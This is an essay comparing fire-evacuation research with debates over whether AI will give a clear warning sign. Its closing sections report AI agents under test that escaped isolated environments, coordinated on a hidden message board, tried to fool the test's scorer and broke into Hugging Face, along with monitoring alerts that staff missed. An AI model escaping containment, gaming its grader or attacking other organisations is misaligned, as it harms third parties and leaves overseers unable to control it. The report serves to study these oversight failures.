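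The value of q can also change within minutes. At Grenfell it was tiny when the first call came, and close to 1 once flames had climbed the outside of the building. The stairs then became more dangerous too, so leaving helped less the longer commanders kept the old advice. By 02.20 smoke on the stairs threatened life, though some people still got through.

In Chicago, people high above the fire would probably have been safer waiting in their offices, as the official plan intended. Those who got back in from the stairs on the 27th floor survived. Some people had smoke on their floors, so staying was also risky. The six who died were on the stairs because of an order to evacuate the whole building, whereas at Grenfell many died after advice to stay. Either instruction is safe only if someone keeps checking that it still fits the fire and can tell people when it doesn't.

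### What contradictory messages do to trust

Kuligowski and Hoskins found that many people on the upper floors were confused when the old recording played after the live order, and looked for someone to tell them which to follow. At least a third of the sample got further instructions from managers or floor wardens. Some managers had seen smoke on their own floors and told their staff to leave regardless of the announcements. Relying on managers and wardens worked reasonably well, but many wardens had already gone home for the day, and a floor with no manager would have had nobody to tell people which message to follow.

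A change of instructions doesn't always slow people down. Most people on floors five to seven reported leaving within five minutes, although they too had first heard that they were safe. They were less confused when they could also see or smell smoke, or when a manager repeated the order to leave. People on the floors above had a harder time because they heard two opposite instructions almost at once and couldn't tell which was out of date.

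At Grenfell, operators told some callers that the fire was still on the fourth floor after it had reached the top of the tower. A caller who could see flames outside a much higher window would have had good reason to doubt whatever the operator said next, including advice to leave. When the advice changed, some operators failed to make clear that callers had to leave.

Kuligowski and Hoskins recommend that a new message mention the old one and explain what has changed. For example, "Ten minutes ago we asked you to stay on your floor. The fire has spread, so please leave now by the north stairs." Someone also has to switch off the old recording.

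## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Bad or outdated instructions caused much of the harm in the tower fires, but not in the clubs, the shops or the drills. The table compares all of these cases. The delay is the pre-evacuation time, which excludes any time before people's first cue.

| Case | First cue | Alarm | Typical delay | What moved people | Did their delay decide the outcome? |
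|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian apartment drills | Bell | Sounded, but some didn't hear it | 2.5 min for those who heard it | The bell | No danger |
| Newcastle station | Bell | Sounded | 8–9 min with the bell alone, 1–1.5 min with directions | Staff and spoken directions | No danger |
| Beverly Hills, Cabaret Room | Announcement from the stage | None | Unknown | The announcement, then smoke | Partly, but the late warning mattered more |
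| Woolworths | Smoke | Sounded late | Unknown, short for most | Smoke | Probably not for most |
| World Trade Center 1993 | Explosion, smoke | None | Averages of 11 and 28 min in two samples | Smoke and other signs of damage | No |
| North tower 2001 | The building moving | Few heard one | 3–5 min | The movement, fear, other people | Rarely, below the impact |
| South tower 2001 | Events next door | Played little part | About 7 min | What they saw, other people | Yes, on the upper floors |
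| The Station | Flames | Sounded after most had started | About 30 seconds | Flames, perhaps the music stopping | Partly, but the doorway mattered more |
| Cook County | Smoke or an announcement | Never sounded | 5 min | Smoke, announcements, other people | Partly, but the locked doors mattered more |
| Office fire 2008 | Recorded message | Worked, but told most people to wait | 10 min | A live order, managers, smoke | No |
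| Grenfell Tower | Smoke, flames, neighbours | No general alarm | Unknown | Smoke, flames, neighbours | Yes, mainly the delay in changing the advice |
| Kočani | Flames | None working | Unknown | Flames, the band | Partly, but the single exit mattered more |
| Crans-Montana | Flames | Unknown | Unknown | Flames | Not yet clear |
| Wang Fuk Court, first tower | Smell, smoke | Switched off | Unknown | Smoke | The late warning mattered more |

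An alarm was the main cue only in the apartments and the Newcastle station, and neither was on fire. In most of the real emergencies, the alarm was missing, switched off, late, or much less striking than what people had just seen or felt. The famous disasters are therefore poor evidence about whether people obey alarms, although writers often cite them for that purpose.

Occupants' hesitation was also seldom the main reason people died. It clearly mattered on the upper floors of the south tower, but in most of the other fatal fires, a late warning, too few usable exits or bad advice did more harm.

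### Delays in many buildings

*A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations* (Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues, 2019) collects the delays of 13,591 people in 16 countries. Its 112 data sets come from nine fires and 103 drills, of which 93 were unannounced. The table gives the lowest and highest average delay, in minutes, for the main types of building. It leaves out two apartment drills in which the alarm worked badly.

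| Building | Drills | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Theatres, cinemas, restaurants and bars | 0.3–0.9 | – |
| Shops | 0.4–1.5 | – |
| Schools, libraries and lecture halls | 0.1–4.0 | – |
| Offices | 0.5–2.7 | 5.4–28.4 |
| Apartments and other residences | 0.6–3.3 | 10.7–13.2 |
| Hotels | 1.5–2.3 | 21.1–73.6 |

Every average from a fire is higher than every average from a drill, but danger may not be the reason. None of the office and hotel fires had an alarm, and both apartment fires happened early in the morning, when many people would have been asleep. The hotel averages may also include guests who had decided to leave but couldn't get out.

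These drills are more favourable to Yudkowsky's claim than the literature on ignored alarms would suggest. When the warning worked, the average delay before people started to leave was usually under two minutes. Even the temporal-three signal, which hardly anyone recognised when they heard it through headphones, produced average delays of between 16 seconds and 1.7 minutes in four drills. People may not need to recognise a sound to respond to it if it is loud, persistent and comes from the ceiling of a building they know. In a metro station drill in China, the delay averaged 27 seconds, so the eight-minute delay in Newcastle may not be typical of stations.

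In six trials in Dutch road tunnels, an alarm got people moving when other cues had not. All 163 people stayed in their stopped cars until a recorded message played, 4.7 to 6.3 minutes after timing began. On average, they set off 0.6 to 1.7 minutes after the message.

The database also supports the suspicion that many apartment residents who responded slowly couldn't hear the bell. In two of Proulx's four mid-rise drills, the alarm worked properly and the average delays were 2.7 and 3.3 minutes. In the other two, it worked badly and the average delays were 8.3 and 10.2 minutes.

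However, the database contains times only for people who left. If half the people in a building never moved, the recorded average could still be one minute. Staff also tell people to leave in many of these places, particularly schools. Lovreglio and colleagues say they can't establish why some data sets were slower than others, because the original studies recorded different things.

Since 2019, researchers have studied more buildings. Rahouti, Lovreglio and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating office buildings evacuations using unannounced fire drills*, studied drills at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva. *Decoding Hospital Evacuation Drills* reports drills in several New Zealand hospital units, where the delay depends largely on how long staff take to get patients ready.

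### Why the slowest people matter more than the average

Delays can't be negative but have no upper limit, so a graph of them usually rises steeply, as most people set off, and then trails away to the right. Lovreglio and colleagues fitted four standard curves with this skewed shape. One is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. In that distribution, delays of at least four times the median are as common as delays of a quarter of the median or less.

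The median of a lognormal distribution follows from the mean and the standard deviation (SD):

median = mean ÷ √(1 + SD² ÷ mean²)

In one of the Canadian apartment drills with a working alarm, the mean delay and standard deviation for 42 people were both 2.7 minutes. The table compares this building with an invented one that has a longer mean delay but less variation, assuming lognormal distributions and 100 people in each building.

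| | Canadian apartments | Invented building |
|---|---|---|
| Mean delay | 2.7 min | 3.0 min |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 min | 1.0 min |
| Median delay | 1.9 min | 2.8 min |
| People who haven't started after 5 min | 12 | 4 |
| People who haven't started after 8 min | 4 | 0 |
| Typical delay of the slowest person | 15 min | 6 min |

The building with the longer average delay empties much sooner than the Canadian one. If smoke filled the stairs after eight minutes, about four people would still be at home in the Canadian building and none in the other. A campaign that got the fastest half of the residents out 30 seconds earlier would improve the average without helping any of those four. They might need a louder bell, a neighbour's knock or someone to carry them downstairs.

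Researchers know least about the slowest people, whose delays matter most for safety. The figures for them are rough because a sample of 42 residents can't show much about what one person in 100 does. Lovreglio and colleagues also warn that some of their curves fit poorly in the tails.

### How other people affect the decision to leave

In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (Kinateder and Warren, 2016), 150 people took part one at a time in what they thought was a study of visual attention. They stood in a laboratory at Brown University and judged whether pairs of pictures matched. After ten minutes a fire alarm went off, with a siren and flashing lights. A third of the participants were alone, a third had a companion who glanced at the alarm and carried on with the task, and a third had a companion who walked out. The companions were working for the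 researchers. Half of the participants did the experiment in a virtual copy of the room, through a headset.

The alarm percentages in the table follow from the study's totals and odds ratios, with 25 people in each group. The first row comes from the smoke-filled room experiment, which measured whether people reported the smoke rather than whether they left.

| Warning | Alone | With passive company | With someone who left |
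|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, 1968 | 75% | 10% | Not tested |
| Alarm, real room | 68% | 12% | 92% |
| Alarm, virtual room | 36% | 24% | 60% |

This comes closer than any of the fires to testing Yudkowsky's claim about alarms. If he is right that an alarm frees people from worrying about how they look, a passive companion should matter much less with an alarm than with smoke. But in the real room, the companion had about the same effect as it did with smoke in 1968. Only three out of 25 people left, even though the siren was common knowledge between the two people in the room. About a third of those who were alone also stayed.

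The comparison is loose. The 1968 figure for passive company is one person out of ten, and that person was with two stooges rather than one. People in a laboratory may also suspect that an alarm is part of the experiment, or expect the researcher to fetch them if it's real. A companion who looks at the alarm and goes back to work provides some evidence that there's no fire.

Kinateder and Warren found that having a companion affected whether people left, but they found no significant effect on how long those who left took to start moving. A drill that records delays only for people who leave would therefore miss most of this effect, which is a serious gap in the database's reassuring averages.

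The experiment also found that one person leaving can prompt others to follow. In *Physiological Arousal or Social Influence* (2026), Adetooto, Woo and colleagues compared this effect with the effect of fear. Each of their 22 participants spent 12 minutes writing about a frightening personal memory, then did a grammar exercise until an alarm of about 100 decibels sounded. A wristband measured their heart rate, skin temperature and sweating. None of these measurements predicted who would leave, but the odds of leaving were about 22 times higher when a companion left than when the companion stayed.

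The experiment had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 1.3 to over 300, so only the direction of the effect is at all certain. The experiment also doesn't show that fear is unimportant in a fire, because being upset by an old memory is different from being afraid of smoke in front of you.

*Social influence during the initial phase of a fire evacuation* (Nilsson and Johansson, 2009) analysed unannounced evacuations of a cinema. Other people's behaviour seemed to matter more when the alarm was unclear and when people sat closer together. In the five evacuations from this research that are in the database, the average delay ranged from 18 to 33 seconds, with standard deviations of only five to seven seconds, so each audience got up almost together. People may have been copying one another, or all waiting for the same point in a message.

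### Embarrassment and the other explanations

A passive companion could keep someone in the room by making them embarrassed to leave or by making the alarm seem less serious. An experiment with pictures removes embarrassment as a possible cause. For the NIST study *Influence of Dispositional and Situational Factors on Human Perceptions of Fire Risk*, Bonny and Leventon showed 40 students photographs of bedroom and kitchen fires at nine stages, from no fire to a room full of flames. After each picture a word appeared, such as "normal", "danger" or "flee", and the student pressed a key to show whether it fitted.

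The researchers estimated the stage at which each student would give a particular answer 75% of the time. On average, students judged the room abnormal at stage 2.8, dangerous at 3.4 and in need of protective action at 4.5. So they recognised that something was wrong well before they thought anyone should act. They had no fellow occupants whose opinions they might worry about, so ambiguity and the habit of assuming that all is well can produce this gap even without embarrassment. However, the stages don't measure the delay in minutes, and none of the students was in the burning room.

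Unfinished tasks and preparations can delay people even when nobody doubts the alarm. Drills in Russian kindergartens, which Lovreglio and colleagues include in their database, nearly isolate this effect. The average delay was 27 seconds in summer but four minutes in winter. In a winter drill in which staff used blankets, it was 39 seconds, presumably because they no longer had to get dozens of small children into coats and boots. Neither a clearer alarm nor less embarrassment would have saved as much time.

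Looking for family is similar, and probably matters most in homes, shops with crèches and other places where family members get separated. It can't explain much of the delay in an office or among students in a laboratory.

Some people wait for someone in authority. In a student thesis at Lund University, *The effects of a researcher's presence during VR experiments*, Siljehav Ozimek and Nilsson (2026) put 54 people in a virtual room where a fire alarm went off. More of them visibly reacted when alone than when a researcher was in the real room with them. Those with a researcher present may have relied on the researcher to deal with any danger, or felt self-conscious about reacting while someone watched. Reacting to a virtual alarm is also very different from leaving a real building.

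People sometimes check for themselves even when an authority gives clear instructions. *A study of staff pre-evacuation behaviors in a Malaysian hotel* (Noumeur, Lovreglio and colleagues, 2024) examined an unannounced drill at a seaside resort in October 2021. A bell rang, and a recorded voice told staff in Malay that this was not a drill and that they should leave immediately. Staff described 30 different sequences of actions. Seventeen began with investigating, and ten with standing by, which included waiting or carrying on with work. Only two began with following the instructions.

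Most of this checking was short. Of the 62 people who gave usable sequences, 41 said they set off within three minutes, while eight took five minutes or more. Staff had no guests in the building to rescue, but they might have felt responsible for finding out what was wrong. People who had been in more drills were more likely to leave within one minute than to take one to three.

Noumeur and colleagues also conclude that knowing the evacuation procedure shortened delays, but in their regression, staff who knew it had almost nine times the odds of delaying one to three minutes rather than a minute or less.

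Embarrassment probably causes some delay, but it isn't the most general cause. Preparation explains how people responded in the kindergartens and much of what happens in homes. Missing information explains more in stations and towers, where people left sooner once they had directions or could see the danger. The evidence for embarrassment is strongest in small groups of strangers with an ambiguous cue, conditions that fit the laboratory experiments much better than most buildings.

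### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Making the alarm clearer wouldn't show whether people fail to respond because they are embarrassed or because they are unsure what the alarm means, since a clearer alarm gives them both more information and a better excuse to respond. Nilsson and Johansson's result about unclear alarms therefore fits either explanation.

An experiment with a one-way screen could help distinguish whether people stay because they would be embarrassed to leave or because they take a companion's calm as information. In one condition, participants would see a calm companion who couldn't see them, so they would have no reason to feel embarrassed in front of the companion. If they still stayed, they would be treating the companion's calm as information. In another, they would know that a stranger was watching them but wouldn't see how the stranger responded, so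 they couldn't learn from the response. If they stayed then, embarrassment would be the better explanation.

The virtual condition in Kinateder and Warren's experiment was a little like this. The researchers told participants that the figure beside them was a recording of an earlier participant, which couldn't judge them. The passive figure reduced the share who left from 36% to 24%, a much smaller drop than in the real room. This could mean that embarrassment accounts for much of the real companion's effect. But the researchers also said they would show each participant's behaviour to the next one, so participants could still expect an audience. The virtual percentages are also imprecise, because each group had only 25 people.

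Rostedt and Andersson (2019) recruited 50 people for an experiment on the same distinction, reported in *The impact of social influence on pre-evacuation behavior*. They used eye tracking to compare normative influence, the wish not to stand out, with informational influence, the use of others' behaviour as evidence. Eye tracking can show whether someone is looking at the alarm, the door or another person, but not, by itself, why. A person may watch a neighbour to learn about the fire or to check whether the neighbour is watching them.

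Testing the other explanations requires different changes. For unfinished tasks, researchers could sound the alarm just after people start a task or just before they finish it. For family ties, they could compare parents whose children are beside them with parents whose children are in another room. For habit, they could randomly assign buildings to have many or few test alarms over a year, then time people's response to an unannounced drill in each. If one of these changes greatly shortened the delay while the alarm and the onlookers stayed the same, embarrassment couldn't be the whole explanation.

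### Weaknesses of the evidence

Only survivors can answer surveys, so surveys probably underestimate how long people waited in fires where waiting was deadly, such as Grenfell. This bias should be small where nearly everyone survived, as in the World Trade Center in 1993.

People are also bad at remembering how long they took and what they did first. In the Malaysian hotel, staff filled in the questionnaire immediately after leaving the building, and the researchers grouped their estimated times into four broad ranges. Even so, 18 of the 80 respondents didn't put their actions in a usable order. Surveys held months or years after a fire, when people have told the story many times, are unlikely to be more accurate. The hotel researchers also say that staff may have described what they thought they should have done.

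Filming a drill avoids relying on people's memories, but people who suspect a drill may dawdle because they are in no danger, or hurry because their manager is watching. The organisations that agree to surprise drills may also be better prepared than others. Virtual reality can safely add smoke and flames, but *Evacuation Behaviour in Crowded Virtual Environment* (Terfurth, Burkard and Gerhold, 2025) describes it as uncertain how far virtual reality results apply to real evacuations. In Kinateder and Warren's experiment, people who were alone were about half as likely to leave the virtual room as the real one.

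Researchers and public inquiries also study disasters far more often than evacuations that went well. As a made-up example, suppose that people leave promptly in 90 out of 100 fires and slowly in the other ten, and that researchers study half of the slow evacuations but only one in 100 of the prompt ones. About 85% of the evacuations they studied would be slow, compared with 10% of all evacuations. This bias is hard to avoid because evacuations that go well rarely lead to an inquiry.

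The places researchers study aren't typical either. Almost 40% of the data sets in the database came from Sweden and the United States, and many of the experiments used university students. Noumeur and colleagues report that more than 95% of fire deaths and injuries occur in low- and middle-income countries, while most data on delays come from rich ones. The hotel staff they studied behaved much like people in Western studies, but they all worked in one building and most had taken part in drills before.

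## What the fire evidence implies for an AI signal

Yudkowsky thinks AI will never have the equivalent of a fire alarm, an event after which people could act on the danger without embarrassment. In a long 2021 reply, Katja Grace takes no position on whether such an event will come, but she doubts that fire alarms work this way or that people need one before they act.

### Grace's account of alarms

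Grace accepts that people take fewer precautions when others are watching, and asks what an alarm could make common knowledge. An alarm can't make it common knowledge that there is a fire, because most alarms are false. If people share only the knowledge that an alarm is ringing, they still have to judge in front of one another how seriously to take it. The shared knowledge could be that there is some small chance of a fire, but hardly anyone knows what chance an alarm implies. The most plausible candidate is that it's time to leave. But everyone knows that people sometimes stay put when an alarm rings, so nobody can be sure that the others take this one as a reason to go.

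Grace suggests several other ways in which alarms might get people out. The table compares them with the fire research.

| Route | How it could work | Evidence from fires and drills |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | People can point to the alarm instead of trusting their own nose | Little direct evidence |
| Authority | Leaving means obeying an order, not showing fear | Strong: staff and spoken directions greatly shortened the delay in Newcastle |
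| Norms | Leaving is what a cooperative person does | Some: 92% of people in a laboratory left when a companion did, against 68% of those alone |
| Prior commitment | People decide beforehand to leave when it rings | Suggestive: apartment residents with a memo and printed instructions mostly left within minutes |
| Unpleasant noise | Staying is painful | Weak: one nursing home resident shut the door to keep the noise out |
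| Alerting | People who are asleep or far away learn of the fire | Strong: at Beverly Hills and Wang Fuk Court, people without an alarm found out late |

Grace guesses that alarms help a good deal by alerting people who have seen no other sign of fire, and that much of the rest of their effect comes from authority. The fires and drills support both guesses.

Grace's own evidence is much thinner. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment in which a smoke alarm also rang. A woman on her own got up to investigate, while people surrounded by calm actors stayed where they were. Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, told Grace that the participants were genuine but that the researchers never wrote up the experiment. In another film, people waited through an alarm until someone in a vest told them to leave. Grace also cites the Woolworths fire and ten tweets about people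 ignoring alarms.

The films are still good evidence, and Kinateder and Warren's experiment with passive companions had similar results. The tweets are poor evidence, because few people would tweet about an alarm that everyone obeyed, and in most drills where the warning worked, people started to leave within two minutes on average. The Woolworths fire doesn't support the point, because most of the customers on the burning floor had left before anyone raised the alarm.

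Grace also doubts that fear of looking frightened fully explains why groups sit still. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure. Those who thought four other people could hear it too were much less likely to help, although none of the others could see what they did. In the smoke-filled room, people on their own typically noticed the smoke in under five seconds, while the first person in a group took 20. Embarrassment about reacting to the smoke can't explain that delay, because the people in the group hadn't seen the smoke yet.

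### Concern that grows by steps

According to Grace, concern usually grows in steps. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person sniffs and says it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next one less awkward. Disaster researchers would call this milling, and many people in the World Trade Center did it.

Grace thinks societies respond to larger risks in the same way. Her examples include the hole in the ozone layer. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led several countries to ban the chemicals responsible, but a smaller group of scientists had already become worried and investigated. Hiroshima fits this pattern less well, because people can all know about a danger without agreeing on what to do. The bombing was very public, yet Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

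These examples show that people can act without an alarm, but not that they act soon enough. Grace picked cases in which people eventually became much more cautious. A list of disasters that people saw coming and failed to prevent would be less encouraging. She concedes that the process doesn't look obviously adequate for AI.

### If fire alarms fail, would an AI signal fail too?

Someone who accepts Grace's evidence might draw a pessimistic conclusion that she doesn't draw herself:

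1. Fire alarms often fail to make people act.
2. An AI signal would be no more effective than a fire alarm.
3. So an AI signal would fail too.

The drills make the first premise doubtful as a general claim. Alarms fail mainly under particular conditions, such as when people can't hear them, are with others who stay calm, have lived through many false alarms, or don't know what to do. Applying this to AI would require showing that those conditions hold there too.

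The second premise treats all signals alike, but an "AI signal" could be anything from a test score to a government order. A bell and a spoken instruction are both public warnings, but they had very different effects in Newcastle.

Pessimists about an AI signal have a much stronger argument if they start from what makes fire alarms succeed rather than from the few that failed. People respond well when they know the way out, have practised using it, and hear from someone with the authority to tell them to leave. Little of this exists for AI, so we should expect an AI signal to work less well than a fire bell in an office. But this is a reason to expect failure only if nobody prepares a response beforehand.

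A slow response can still succeed. Eight minutes of hesitation would have been fatal near the stage at the Station nightclub, but it made no difference to most people on the lower floors of the World Trade Center's north tower.

### If Yudkowsky is wrong about fire alarms, does his conclusion survive?

Much of Yudkowsky's case about AI draws on the history of technology rather than on fires. He points out that in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939, three years before he oversaw the first nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it this badly, everyone else is unlikely to agree that one is near.

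A defender of the essay can therefore set the fire alarms aside:

1. No event before AGI will convince nearly everyone that AGI is close.
2. People who wait for such an event will start too late.
3. So people should not wait for one.

Neither premise depends on how people respond to fire alarms. The defender can even say that the fire research strengthens the conclusion. If people sometimes sit through a real alarm, then anyone waiting for an AI alarm must hope both that it comes and that people respond to it.

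This works as an argument against waiting if its premises are true. The support for the first premise is selective, since Wright's and Fermi's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong. But the premise doesn't need to be certain, because even a moderate chance that no clear sign will come is a good reason to start preparing.

However, Yudkowsky also predicts that without an alarm, most people will go on feeling uncertain and put off acting until it is too late to help much. This prediction does depend on psychology. If embarrassment holds people back and only an alarm can remove it, they will not act. But if they also respond to mounting evidence, to colleagues who leave and to orders, they may act without an alarm, as most people in the south tower did. Some of them ignored an announcement telling them to go back.

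So the advice not to wait for an alarm still holds, but the prediction that people won't act without one has much less support. The fire research doesn't strengthen his whole case, because it also shows people leaving for reasons he gives little weight to.

His prediction could still come true if people have too little time to act. Most of the crowd at the Station started to leave within half a minute, without waiting for the alarm, but 100 people still died. People will have time to argue about each new sign if AI becomes dangerous gradually. But if the danger becomes obvious only shortly before it is too late, growing concern won't save them, even if they aren't embarrassed. Studies of fires can't show which is more likely.

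### How an AI signal differs from a fire alarm

The table compares an alarm in an ordinary office with a signal that advanced AI is near or dangerous.

| | Office fire alarm | AI signal |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | A marked door to the street | No agreed equivalent: a pause, tighter security and new laws are all candidates |
| Rehearsal | Regular drills | Little that involves more than one company |
| Who can give the order | A manager, warden or fire officer | Companies over their own work, governments within their own borders |
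| Cost of leaving | Perhaps 15 minutes | Weeks or months of work, and perhaps a lead over competitors |
| Acting alone | Protects the person who leaves | May protect nobody if others carry on |
| Time for milling | Seconds to minutes | Unknown, possibly years |
| All-clear | Firefighters check the building | No agreed test |

Most of these differences make an AI signal less likely to work. A warning that AI has become dangerous, without instructions, resembles the minimal announcements in Newcastle, which did little to get people moving when they had to choose between several routes.

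The one possible advantage of an AI signal over a fire alarm is that it leaves time for milling, when people check with each other before acting. Asking questions for a week would be absurd in a fire, but it may be sensible if a developer needs to find out why a model misbehaved. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check and then decides what to do.

The difference in what people achieve by acting alone changes the role of common knowledge. Someone who walks out of a burning building is safer whatever the others do. An AI developer that stops work may only fall behind. Suppose that if its rivals pause, a developer gains B by pausing too, and that if they carry on, it loses C by pausing alone. Let q be the chance that they pause. The developer should pause when

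q × B > (1 − q) × C

So q must be greater than C ÷ (B + C). If the loss from pausing alone is three times the gain from a joint pause, the developer must be more than 75% sure that its rivals will stop. It might conclude from alarming results in its own laboratory that a joint pause would be valuable, but it can't infer its rivals' plans from them. A public signal can raise q if every developer has promised to respond to it and knows that the others have seen it.

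Common knowledge may therefore matter more for AI than in fires, although the obstacle for AI developers is competition rather than embarrassment. But if a developer would do best by carrying on while its rivals pause, B is negative, and no signal will be enough unless someone enforces the pause.

### Building an alarm

Grace points out that people build fire alarms and teach one another what they mean. Someone decided in advance how much smoke should set off a detector, what noise it should make and what everyone should do on hearing it. That person could be cautious without embarrassment, because writing a rule years before any fire doesn't look like panic. If people had instead found an object that made a noise near fires, Grace doubts they would run outside so readily.

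She suggests doing the same for AI. People would choose something measurable, agree beforehand what reaching a certain level means, and call on particular organisations to take particular precautions when it reaches that level. The measure could be useful without being very accurate, as fire alarms are.

Some AI developers already have rules like this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties levels of dangerous capability to precautions the company must take. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI had paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security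 requirements, and planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Given suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra was the first model the company gave this rating.

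In several ways this worked as a fire alarm should. OpenAI had set the trigger and the response in advance, had the authority to carry out the response, and acted on a possibility without waiting for proof.

But the rule binds only OpenAI, so it does little to raise a developer's confidence that its rivals will stop. OpenAI also sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. The prescribed response is to add safeguards and then continue, and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by December. The arrangement is closer to the pre-alarm at King's College, which sends a trained person to look, than to an evacuation alarm.

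People would also need to be taught what a public alarm means. Hardly anyone in Proulx and Laroche's test recognised the standard evacuation signal, and most people would probably have even less idea what to do if they saw the word "Critical" on a company's website.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, meaning they could carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves. OpenAI kept them in isolated environments without direct internet access, but some got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

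Staff had received several warnings by then, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents in the test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
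| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared server | They took it offline, fixed some flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff investigated and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

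The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert of 27 June. The people who checked the alert already knew that the agents were using a message board, and they had plenty of time to stop the test. When testing resumed on 7 July, agents were back on the internet within about a day.

The test supplied an innocent explanation, which is one likely reason for the advice of 27 June. Staff running a test of hacking skills expect to see hacking, just as the audience at the Station expected to see sparks. Someone may also have been reluctant to interrupt colleagues' work over what could have been nothing, but the ambiguity of the warning is enough to explain the decision.

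The failure on 5 July looks more like the confusion at Woolworths, where the alarm depended on messages passing between the right people. One team had seen the message board in May and others had found it in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about it or understand what it meant.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the hack until a week after it happened.

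### Who investigated, and what OpenAI changed

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

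OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, although the investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident or what it planned to change. The account of the missed warnings therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements, which are weaker evidence than firefighters' public testimony about Grenfell or Wang Fuk Court. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and thinks these investigations could take weeks or months.

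On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage. Fortune reported that OpenAI also paused training new models for two weeks. The company further isolated its test environments and expanded its monitoring of the models' reasoning.

The most relevant change is that staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working out who may order a pause. In June, staff could trace an alert to misbehaving agents and still let the test run. The new rule makes stopping the default but allows a short check first, which is how people should respond to a fire alarm if the building might burn fast.

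OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging but unsurprising, since it is easier to catch an incident after studying it. The rule won't be properly tested until staff have had months of false alerts at inconvenient hours.

### The incident as a signal to everyone else

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. One of the investigators wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that it "might be the last one we get".

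Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already shown people who followed them that models could carry out such an attack. The incident added a real victim and proof that agents would attack another company without anyone telling them to.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have changed his mind somewhat. Forkast reported that in 2023 he had dismissed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development, saying it missed most of the technical nuance. After the break-in he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Yet Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that in the week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Altman was in Washington pushing for the speedy rollout of the company's latest model. The two positions can be consistent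 if the rollout has better safeguards, but they show that a warning shot does little to settle what to do next.

Members of Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In the weeks after the incident, OpenAI gave orders about its own work while outsiders asked for more information, argued about what had happened and drafted proposals. This milling was a reasonable start, but nobody was in a position to tell every developer what to do.

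The incident also shows how much judgement goes into applying a preset threshold. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that found unknown flaws and could "successfully attack hardened production environments" without human direction. That sounds close to OpenAI's definition of Critical, but the first model it rated Critical was Astra, which played no part in the break-in. OpenAI may have had good reason not to apply the rating earlier, since hundreds of agents had pooled their discoveries over several days, and the definition requires a model to succeed against many well-protected systems. Still, a rival or a government relying on the threshold as an alarm would have received no warning from it in July.

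### A delay that no incident prompted

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, another leading AI developer, announced a longer pause than OpenAI's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also planned to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into further capabilities.

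This delay is easier to explain if concern grows by steps, as Grace thinks, than if developers act only after an alarm. Anthropic's own models had been involved in security incidents that year, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training, so a delay was less unusual than it would have been a year earlier. Amodei could be right that no single event led to the decision, even if all of these events made it easier. As with the people who left the south tower, it may be impossible to say which cue was decisive.

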